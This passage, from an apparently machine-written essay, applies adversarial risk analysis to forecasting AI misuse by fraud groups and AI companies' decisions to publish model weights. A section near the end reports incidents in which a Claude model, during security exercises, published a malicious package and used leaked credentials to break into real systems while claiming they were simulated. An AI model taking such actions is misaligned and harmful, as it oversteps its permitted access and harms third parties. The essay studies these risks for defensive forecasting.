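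More records of the same kind would not help the developer choose between the four explanations, because all four predict the same number. Experts could judge one of them more likely, but she would then be relying on their judgement rather than on her data.

### What data would help

The developer could start by finding out where banned attackers go. Providers already link some attackers' activity across services. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted the same attacker that Anthropic flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware, and asked it about further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model.

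Suppose a developer bans 100 groups and other providers later find 40 of them. The share that gave up is between 0 and 60%, since the other 60 may have stopped, escaped detection or moved to open-weight models. If police find evidence on seized computers that 25 of the 60 moved to open-weight models, the upper limit falls to 35%. This range is less precise than a single estimate, but it doesn't require guessing what the missing groups did.

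The gap is hardest to fill for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that their developers cannot monitor how people use them or trace an instance of misuse to its source. Evidence therefore has to come from the attacks themselves, such as victims' reports and investigators' examinations of the attackers' tools. If detected misuse of the hosted model fell by two-thirds while victims reported as much AI-assisted fraud as before, deterrence would be unlikely to explain the drop. Investigators would need to look for signs of AI in the same way throughout, or the trend in these reports would have the same problem as the trend in Anthropic's accounts.

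To help identify attackers' preferences, a forecaster could compare the choices of known groups before and after their options change, for example through a strong open-weight release, a price cut or a new safeguard. She should count an open-weight model as an option only from when those groups could run it, which may be well after its publication. She could measure a safeguard's effect on misuse of the hosted model by testing it on a random half of customer groups, but she would need outside evidence to learn where the attackers who left had gone.

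Banned groups cannot represent people who considered an attack but never opened an account. To estimate how many were deterred, researchers would have to find potential attackers without going through any AI provider, perhaps through criminal forums, seized messages or interviews with convicted fraudsters. They could then ask which tools each person considered, which they used and why they rejected the others. Convicted fraudsters are also a selected group, since the police caught them, but that selection does not depend on which AI model they chose.

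## Forecasting what AI developers will do

A strong new open-weight model gives the fraud group another tool, so a developer who wants to forecast misuse must also forecast what other AI companies will release. ARA applies too, because its "opponent" does not have to be an enemy. In an example from Banks and colleagues, an employee asking for a raise does better if she first works out what her boss values and how he will decide.

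AI companies are in some ways easier to forecast than criminals. They are few and publicly known, and they repeatedly publish policies and launch models. But they watch one another, so one company's release can change another's plans, and a company can read a forecast about itself before it decides.

### Will the company publish the weights?

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a rival will publish the weights of its new flagship model within 90 days of launch. The rival could keep the model in-house, give it to selected partners, sell access through its own service, publish only a smaller version's weights, or publish the full weights. Because it cannot take the weights back once they are published, it has a reason to wait, and it may still publish them after the 90 days have passed.

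A workable rule is to resolve the question as yes if, by the 90th day, anyone can download the full weights from an official company account. Leaks, smaller models and promises to release the weights do not count.

Two Chinese launches in autumn 2026 show why the wording matters. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October through its own apps and service, and Kimi's launch post promised the full weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described only an intention until the weights appeared. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The question of whether Moonshot would release the weights resolved as yes within two weeks of the launch.

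Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, adds that Alibaba did not mention the flagship's weights and promised only to open smaller Qwen4 models. It also reports that the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, was the first in the Max series with public weights, and that Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks in the announcement. The 90 days run until 14 February 2027, so this question is still open, and the smaller models should not count towards a yes.

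### What the company wants

The forecaster can score each option on the company's aims and weight the scores, as with the fraud group's options. Here is an invented company:

| Aim | Weight | Publish | Keep closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reputation with programmers | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding trouble with regulators | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
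| Fit with national policy | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | 0.550 | 0.585 |

Keeping the model's weights closed scores slightly higher than publishing them, and a probit with a σ of 0.1 puts the probability of publication at 36%. If the forecaster moves 0.1 of the priority weight from revenue to reputation, publishing scores higher by 0.075 and the probability rises to 77%. Few outsiders know a company's priorities to within 0.1, so she should draw the priority weights from ranges instead of relying on one set.

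Public evidence can narrow those ranges, but it is easy to read too much into it. For example, a developer that removes hacking data will not necessarily release its model's weights. A developer planning a release has reason to remove such data, because filters on a hosted service cannot protect a model that people run themselves. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. But Stan reports that Alibaba also removed data aimed at improving attack skills from Qwen4-Max, whose weights it kept closed. Technical preparations may be more informative. Huawei announced software support for running K3.1 Pro on its chips, and such work can reveal a planned release if it becomes visible beforehand.

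### What the company expects its rivals to do

Publishing a model's weights is often more attractive if a rival publishes too. Many developers judge a release by its *marginal risk*, which Zhang defines as how much a model adds to existing risks. If a rival's open-weight model already has the same dangerous capabilities, releasing another adds little risk. A company that keeps its weights private may also lose users to the rival.

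Suppose that publishing is worth 0.7 to the company if its rival publishes and 0.3 if the rival does not, and that withholding is worth 0.5 either way. If the company gives the rival a probability *q* of publishing, its expected utility from publishing is:

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

This is more than 0.5 only if *q* is above 0.5. The forecaster doesn't know *q*. If she treats all values from 0.2 to 0.8 as equally likely, half of that range is above 0.5, so her forecast is 50%. If the rival then gives a hint that moves the range to 0.3 to 0.9, her forecast rises to 67%, even though the company's aims haven't changed.

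If the rival has the same utilities, there are two equilibria in which each company is sure what the other will do. Both publish in one, and neither does in the other. The forecaster can't tell from game theory alone which to expect. The order of moves also matters. If the company decides first and knows that the rival will see its choice, the rival will copy it, since 0.7 is better than 0.5 and 0.5 is better than 0.3. Publishing is then worth a certain 0.7 to the company, so it publishes.

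Banks and colleagues suggest treating the actions of several rivals as conditionally independent to save computation. This is risky when the rivals are companies that watch each other. The fraud group may need only one good open-weight model. If two companies each have a 50% chance of publishing one, the chance that at least one does is 75% if they decide independently, but only 50% if they always make the same choice.

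Banks and colleagues' business example is an auction in which Daphne and Apollo bid for a rare book. Daphne values the book at $175. She thinks Apollo expects her to bid by habit, in which case his best reply is to bid 90% of what the book is worth to him. She thinks it is worth between $140 and $200 to him, most likely $170, so she expects him to bid between $126 and $180, most likely $153. Her best bid *x* maximises (175 − *x*) times the chance that *x* beats his bid. Banks and colleagues give this bid as $161.67, but their own assumptions lead to about $156, which raises her expected profit from $10.26 to $11.50.

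A model launch resembles this auction because each side has to guess the other's choice. But Daphne has one aim, measured in dollars, and one number to choose. The AI company has several aims, so its decision is much harder to reconstruct.

### Models of AI races

A growing literature models AI development as a race in which cutting corners on safety buys speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, lets two countries choose between racing and pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the chance that the leader wins is a logit function of its lead, with a parameter σ for technological uncertainty. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1, and racing against an equal that pauses gives it this chance of winning:

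1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ))

If σ is 0.1, racing raises its chance from 50% to 82%, but if σ is 1, only to 54%. Like the scale parameter in a choice model, σ heavily affects the conclusion, and nobody has measured it. The result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly depends on an assumed rate of learning about safety, because its two states gain safety from further research, with diminishing returns, but risk losing the race while they wait.

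Such models can suggest what to ask about a company, but they do not forecast its decisions.

Experiments offer some evidence on how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

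Players chose the unsafe option about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Their rivals' behaviour predicted their choices, but their own attitudes to risk did not. In the fullest model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the other player had just made one. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their preregistered predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before a forecaster relies on them heavily.

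Applying them to weight releases requires a further assumption, because publishing weights is not the same as cutting corners. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max less than two weeks after Moonshot published the weights of its own model. Qwen4-Max trailed competitors on most of the benchmarks Alibaba reported, but Alibaba did not publish its weights.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same race game with leading language models and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. If a forecaster had language models play ten companies and they all chose alike, their agreement would therefore be poor evidence for a forecast near 0 or 100%.

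### Promises and policies as evidence

A company's statement is stronger evidence of its plans when companies with other plans would rarely make it. Suppose half of the companies in Moonshot's position end up publishing. If 60% of those promise a date beforehand, compared with 5% of the rest, a dated promise raises the forecast from 50% to 92%. Praise for openness commits a company to less, so it is weaker evidence. If 80% of the companies that publish express it and so do 50% of the others, it raises the forecast only to 62%.

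A promise to publish by a set date also changes the decision itself. If breaking it would reduce trust in the company from the earlier example, and the company counts that loss as 0.2, the value of withholding falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Publishing is then better whenever the company sees any chance that its rival will publish.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos shows how a company can act consistently with its statements and still surprise people. In April 2026, it restricted the Mythos Preview model to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). In a statement quoted by the vendor WaveSpeed, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make the Preview generally available, but eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of this class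 safely.

On 9 June, less than three months after restricting the Preview, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group. The June launch would have resolved as yes a question about whether the public would get a Mythos-class model within 90 days, but it would not have counted if the question had specified a model without those safeguards. Anthropic published no weights in either case, so both questions concern access.

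*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory's choice between releasing a model to everyone at once, giving defenders a head start and withholding it from everybody. The laboratory's payoff is the benefit to defenders minus a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the paper's main calculation gives a head start of 24 weeks, and the same calculation with one software flaw instead of two gives 12 weeks.

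Anthropic's actual interval before Fable 5 was closer to the shorter figure, but this is a weak test because the model leaves out safeguards and competition between laboratories, both of which probably affected the timing. Outsiders also can't observe what delay costs a laboratory. Landolt and colleagues chose a cost from a range in which some head start is best, so their choice partly built in the prediction of a head start. For Mythos, however, a head start remained best at every cost they examined. A forecaster could put a probability distribution on the cost and get a distribution of release dates instead of a single date.

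Formal safety policies are harder to interpret than promises. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which a company applies particular safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a model crosses the threshold, a 0.8 chance that the company's tests then detect this, and a 0.9 chance that the company then follows its policy and withholds the weights. The policy would have only a 0.36 chance of stopping publication.

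The last of these numbers is the hardest to estimate because, as Zhang notes, it is unclear whether companies would keep such commitments under pressure. Companies can also rewrite their commitments, and by 2026 the policies that Landolt and colleagues cite had reached version 3.3 at Anthropic and 3.1 at Google DeepMind. Tests can also be inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

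### Who decides, and how often

Describing an AI company as if it had a single set of aims hides disagreements inside it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Forecasters could not have predicted either event by assuming that everyone at OpenAI wanted the same things.

Suppose that the heads of research, sales and safety have chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 of favouring publication, and that they make up their minds independently. The forecast depends on who has the authority:

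| Rule | Chance of publication |
|---|---|
| Research decides alone | 80% |
| Majority of the three | 43% |
| Research decides, safety can veto | 16% |
| All three must agree | 6% |

Finding out who approves a release may therefore improve the forecast more than estimating anyone's preferences more accurately. If the forecaster can't find out, she can take a weighted average of the forecasts under each possible approval rule.

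Past decisions are a useful check, but there are few of them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3. With starting counts of 1 for publishing and 1 for withholding, the Dirichlet-multinomial formula gives a (1 + 3)/(2 + 3), or 80%, chance that it will publish the next model's weights. For Qwen4-Max, the forecast depends on which past models count as comparable. Counting only Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights were published, gives 67%. Adding two of the earlier Max models, whose weights were closed, lowers it to 40%. Including Alibaba's many smaller open models would make the forecast much higher, but Alibaba seems to treat its flagships differently.

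Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus score people's forecasts of when AI companies will release models. Those scores measure direct forecasts, so they can't show whether modelling the company's decision would improve accuracy. Ten companies with three major launches a year each would take more than four years to supply the 126 independent questions required by the earlier calculation. It would take longer if the companies copied one another, because their launches would be less independent.

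### When the forecast changes the decision

Brown and Cox's attacker made a forecast wrong by avoiding the attacks the defender expected. A forecast about AI companies can also be self-fulfilling.

Return to the two companies that each want to publish only if the other probably will. The forecaster treats each company's belief about the other as equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. She then publishes one forecast for both, and each company moves its belief halfway towards it:

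| Published forecast | Each company's belief about the other | Chance that each publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10–0.40 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.25–0.55 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.35–0.65 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.45–0.75 | 83% |
| 100% | 0.60–0.90 | 100% |

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each be correct once the forecaster announced them. If she announced 100%, both companies would release their weights and she would get a perfect Brier score, but she would have caused the releases she predicted. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for instance if a forecast of release prompts a regulator to step in.

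A developer who needs the forecast only for her own planning can keep it private. A researcher who wants a public record of her accuracy can deposit the forecast with a third party and reveal it after the question resolves. If a forecaster has to publish beforehand, she should work out how the companies would respond to each number she might announce. If more than one number would prove correct once announced, she should say so.

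## When the opponent's preferences are misjudged, hidden or missing

Few outsiders know what an AI company or a fraud group really wants. ARA can still work if its distribution over the opponent's preferences gives reasonable weight to values near the true ones, and if its list of options includes those the opponent is choosing among. If either condition fails, running more simulations will not help. Banks and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their example of an employee who asks for a raise, who will probably be disappointed if she has misread how her boss thinks.

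In the earlier hand calculation, the forecaster put the fraud group's threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 and got a 28.1% chance of an attempt, or 12.5% with a new safeguard. Suppose the true threshold is 0.2 and she is right about everything else. The group is then certain to try without the safeguard and has a 75% chance of trying with it. The safeguard is worth $250,000, not the $87,500 she calculated, so she might wrongly turn it down if it costs $100,000.

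She may not learn from experience, either. She gave no probability to thresholds below 0.3, so if the group attacks after estimating its chances at 0.25 in its own messages, the attempt is impossible under her model. If she had given those lower thresholds even 5%, the attempt would have moved all her probability to them.

### One record, many explanations

Suppose attacker A estimates his chance of success at 0.6 and has a threshold of 0.4, while attacker B estimates his at 0.3 and has a threshold of 0.1. Both attack today. Each has a margin of 0.2 over his threshold, so a probit with a σ of 0.2 gives each an 84% chance of attacking.

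Then a safeguard halves each attacker's estimate of his chance of success. A's estimate falls to 0.3, below his threshold, and he stops. B's falls to 0.15, still above his threshold of 0.1, and he continues. The probit forecasts are now 31% for A and 60% for B, but nobody could have told the two apart from records of their earlier attacks. If the safeguard had instead lowered both estimates by the same amount, the two would have responded alike, and knowing the margin would have been enough to forecast their responses.

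Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The fraud group's record therefore fits a group that wants money and pursues it competently, a group that wants nothing and acts from habit, and a group that wants to lose money but always chooses the actions that least serve that aim.

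Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that absurd explanations such as pure habit are among the simplest. Reversing both the wants and the planner in an explanation makes the program barely longer. An observer therefore needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which the observer cannot get from observation alone.

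This is less damaging for a forecaster than for the machine Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, which acts on a person's behalf and for which a reversed reward function could be disastrous. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A forecaster who knew that about a group would not need to know its preferences, so it wouldn't matter to her whether the group was greedy or perfectly perverse. But she has seen the group only under the old safeguards and has to predict what it will do under new ones.

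*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies that extension. It shows that under the standard models of behaviour, including a noisy one that resembles logit, the inferred preferences may not carry over to a setting where actions have different consequences, such as one with a new safeguard. A slight error about those consequences can also lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. These are worst-case results, however, and one depends on agents who barely care about any outcome. Skalse and Abate expect such agents to be rare.

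Other work examines what an observer could learn if she knew how people err. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that she could deduce a person's preferences from his behaviour and the form of his irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming rationality can leave an observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour, while a correct model of the irrationality lets her learn from the mistakes too. In both cases, she must still find out how her particular opponent errs.

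ARA gets its normative assumptions from experts, who judge the threshold and the perceived chance of success separately. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. Experts can use these shared assumptions, but may still misjudge a criminal whose life is nothing like their own.

Watching the same attacker before and after a change gives better evidence. If he carries on after his perceived chance has halved, his threshold must be below half the original estimate. If he stops, it lies between half the original estimate and the full estimate. Messages in which the group discusses its chances also help, because they show what it believes separately from what it chooses.

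### Several kinds of attacker in one record

Suppose 100 groups all put their chances of success at 0.6. Half of them will attack if their chances are at least 0.1, and the other half only if their chances are at least 0.9, so 50% attack. If a safeguard lowers every group's estimate to 0.3, the same 50% will still attack. An analyst who treats the groups as one typical attacker will wrongly predict a large drop. Seeing half of them attack at 0.6, the analyst will set the threshold there, because a probit model gives a 50% forecast when the estimate equals the threshold. With a σ of 0.2, the model then predicts that only 7% will attack after the safeguard.

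Records of the same groups over several releases can reveal the mistake. If all the groups were alike and each attacked at random half the time, only about 6 in 100 would attack at all of four releases, compared with 50 in the mixed population. The analyst should then model each kind of group separately and weight the forecasts by how common each kind is. This is harder when nobody can tell which group made which attack. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha note in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* that park rangers usually can't tell which poachers left which signs, so researchers often fit a single model to all the poachers.

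### Aims that change with the tools

A threshold measured for one model can be wrong for the next. In the earlier example, a fraud campaign cost the group $10,000 and brought in $50,000 if it worked. The group also gave up $10,000 it could have earned with its present tools, so its threshold was a 0.4 chance of success. Suppose a new model also lets the same people earn $30,000 from extortion instead over the same period. The fraud campaign must now bring in an expected $40,000 to be worthwhile, so its threshold doubles to 0.8. A developer who forecasts only fraud will see the group lose interest in it and may credit her safeguards for the change.

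In this example, the group still wants money, and only the best way of getting it has changed. Real records seldom show so clearly whether aims or methods have changed. Between the two halves of the year that Guru and colleagues studied, the use of Claude to develop attack tools fell by 12% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use to search for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Attackers may have changed their aims or found that AI now helped with a later stage of the same crime, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting that stage.

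Repeated errors in the same direction after a release suggest that the old thresholds no longer apply. The forecaster can reduce this problem by eliciting values for outcomes, such as money or publicity, rather than for particular methods. She should also ask the experts again whenever a new capability makes another kind of crime practical.

### Attackers who mislead the model

An attacker who knows that a defender learns from past attacks can choose some attacks to mislead her. Butler and colleagues study this for quantal response. Their defender fits one λ to everyone's attacks and plans her defence around it. Most attackers behave naturally, but one perfectly rational attacker first skews the attack data and then exploits the resulting defence.

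Take two targets, one of which is worth 1 more to attackers than the other. If the ordinary attackers have a λ of 1, about 73 of their 100 attacks hit the better target. The deceiver adds 25 attacks:

| Where he sends his 25 attacks | Attacks on the better target | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| All to the worse target | 73 of 125 | 0.34 |
| All to the better target | 98 of 125 | 1.29 |

The attacker can produce roughly any value in between by mixing the two. If the fitted λ is too low, the defender spreads her guards too evenly and leaves the better target exposed.

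A defender who sees 73 of 125 attacks on the better target, and knows that 25 of the 125 may be deceptive, can infer that the ordinary attackers sent between 48 and 73 of their 100 attacks there. Their λ is therefore between 0 and about 1, and she picks the defence with the best worst-case result over that range. Butler and colleagues can narrow the range by assuming that the deceiver chooses the distortion that benefits him most.

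In the simulated games, a defender who ignored the deception did much worse as the share of deceptive attacks grew. Her results declined much less with the correction. However, the simulated defender knows what each target is worth to the attackers and what share of the attacks is deceptive, and an AI developer knows neither.

A deceiver also has to waste attacks, while every other attacker shares the benefit of a weaker defence. A small fraud group is therefore unlikely to bother, though a state might. Holding back while the developer tests a safeguard takes less effort and is harder to notice. She should be suspicious if skilled attackers make oddly poor choices, then change their behaviour as soon as she has settled on a defence. A method such as MATCH gives attackers less to manipulate because it does not rely on a fitted choice model.

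### Options missing from the list

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a developer may see a group keep using an old model and infer that the new safeguards deterred it, when in fact the group could not get an account.

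In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, an observer whose list of the person's options was too short tended to become overconfident about the person's aims. An observer whose list was too long, but still contained the person's best option, tended to be underconfident. Most errors did little harm, since the median loss was zero for every kind of error they tried. In the worst cases, the observer's list and the person's list each contained options that the other lacked, and the best option was only on the observer's list, so the observer could infer the opposite of the truth.

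Freedman and colleagues consider a missing option easy to detect if the person chooses it, because the observer then sees a choice she thought impossible. They advise falling back on a safe default when this happens. For a developer, this could mean restricting access until she has revised her list of options.

Anthropic's records show that the alarm may never go off. Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. But the highest-risk attacker stood out for building a system in which Claude chained the stages of an attack together and made decisions with little human help, and the catalogue had no category for that. This group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used, but received the maximum risk score of 100.

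A forecaster should therefore also look for cases that fall into the same categories but turn out very differently. When she finds some, she can ask investigators to describe them in their own words before assigning them to categories.

### Harm without an attacker

Sometimes the opponent is missing from the analysis altogether. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

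Nobody involved wanted these break-ins, so a forecast based on human attackers' aims would have put their probability at zero. The problem can also occur without a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

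A forecaster who treated the AI model as the opponent would soon face the problem of attackers A and B. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. It might have attacked because it thought the targets were fake, or because it would pursue the task whether or not they were real. In July, Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation. Anthropic then reran the model from points within the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This favours the second explanation, which Anthropic calls recklessness, combined with biased reading of the evidence.

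Nobody can rerun a criminal group's decision in this way. For an AI model, reruns also provide a direct forecast that needs no utilities. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The first three incidents comprised six of the roughly 141,000 runs Anthropic had searched, or about 1 in 23,500, but that average is a poor guide to how a model will act once it is in the dangerous situation. The replica is also an imperfect guide, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

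Accidents therefore need their own term in the risk estimate. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 exercises a year, 1% of them have an open connection by mistake, and the model acts harmfully in 30% of those. The developer should expect six incidents a year. Proper isolation would reduce that number whatever the model's motives, and Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four of its own incidents.

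### How robust ARA is to these errors

Supporters of ARA can reply that every method relies on assumptions about the opponent, and that ARA at least makes the uncertainty in those assumptions explicit. Banks and colleagues add that ARA solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria.

Ekin and colleagues tested this on their example of a company choosing among ten levels of protection. They varied the hacker's appetite for risk and his beliefs 10,000 times and found the company's best level each time. Level 8, the equilibrium choice, was best in only 25% of cases, and in the worst case it left the company's expected utility 42.5% below the best achievable. Level 9, the choice under ARA, was best in 42% of cases.

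Level 9 was therefore not the best choice in most cases either, and Ekin and colleagues do not report how much worse it did than the best choice in those cases. The difference is probably modest. Level 9 costs €450,000 more than no extra protection, and an attack on it has a 1% chance of causing a €7 million loss, so in money terms the expected regret can't be much above €500,000. But a company that bought the strongest protection without forecasting anything would have done just as well.

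*Adversarial classification* (2018) reports a second test, in which an attacker tries to get malicious items past a filter. ARA performed about as well as the game-theoretic solution when the attacker's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, and better when they were further away.

Both tests favour ARA in one respect, because the researchers varied the attacker around the same central values they had given ARA. ARA's distribution was therefore both wide and centred in the right place. The tests show that ARA copes with scatter around a good guess, but not how it copes with a bad one, such as a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for a threshold that is really 0.2.

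The forecaster can protect herself against a bad guess by widening her ranges, but this makes the forecast less informative. With the same midpoints as in the hand calculation, the forecast is 12.5% if both ranges are 0.2 wide, 28.1% if they are 0.4 wide and 38.3% if they are 0.8 wide. If she has no information, both inputs run from 0 to 1 and the forecast is 50%.

Even with no facts about the group, the model gives a precise answer about safeguards. Halving an estimate that could be anywhere from 0 to 1 lowers the forecast from 50% to 25%, so the safeguard appears to prevent half of all attempts.

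As with the near-identical open-weight models, the forecast depends on how she divides the options. If she knows nothing about the options and gives each the same probability, the new model gets 50% when the only alternative is "anything else", but only 25% when she splits "anything else" into three. She should try at least two reasonable ways of dividing the options and report the range if the forecast changes a lot.

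### Testing the forecast and preparing for its failure

*Sensitivity analysis* checks whether a decision still holds when its assumptions change. In Ekin and colleagues' version, the analyst draws many plausible sets of aims and beliefs, finds the best defence for each, and records the *regret*, which is how much worse the proposed defence would do than the best one. She rejects the proposal if the regret exceeds a preset limit. For ARA, she should vary the distributions themselves, not just draw more values from the existing ones.

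Suppose the safeguard from the hand calculation costs $60,000:

| Assumption about the threshold | Chance of an attempt | With the safeguard | Loss avoided | Regret if she buys | Regret if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 28.1% | 12.5% | $87,500 | 0 | $27,500 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 50% | 28.1% | $143,750 | 0 | $83,750 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 12.5% | 3.1% | $43,750 | $16,250 | 0 |
| Always 0.1 above the estimate | 0% | 0% | 0 | $60,000 | 0 |

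The best choice depends on the assumption, so the decision is not robust. Ekin and colleagues would have her gather more information about the group and, if the best choice still depends on the assumption, minimise the largest regret. The largest regret is $60,000 if she buys and $83,750 if she doesn't, so she should buy. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* applies a related idea to level-k reasoning by setting bounds on uncertain inputs and planning for the worst combination within them.

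Weights and ranges can't cover an action that isn't on the list, so the forecaster should also set aside a *reserve probability* for unlisted actions. She can base it on how often her past lists omitted what happened. If 1 of the last 20 incidents was something she had not listed, the Dirichlet-multinomial formula with starting counts of 1 and 1 gives a reserve of 2/22, or 9%. She then multiplies her other forecasts by 0.91, which lowers a forecast of 28.1% to 25.6%.

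The reserve is only a rough direct forecast, and it will be too low if unlisted behaviour falls within existing categories, as it did in the orchestrated attack. But it gives general defences, such as the ability to suspend accounts quickly, some value against unlisted attacks, whereas a forecast without a reserve would give them none. If an unlisted attack would cost $1 million and quick suspension would halve the damage, then under a forecast with the reserve, the ability to suspend accounts quickly is worth about $45,000.

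Some defences are worth adopting without forecasting the opponent's choice, because they are cheap, work whoever causes the harm, or guard against harm that is unacceptable at any plausible probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but acknowledge that strong guarantees are difficult when developers cannot fully explain how their models work.

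Guarantees are easier to give for the equipment around a model. An engineer can physically disconnect a test machine from the internet without knowing what the model will try to do. But the value of a fraud safeguard that also turns away honest customers depends on how many attackers it would deter and where they would go instead.
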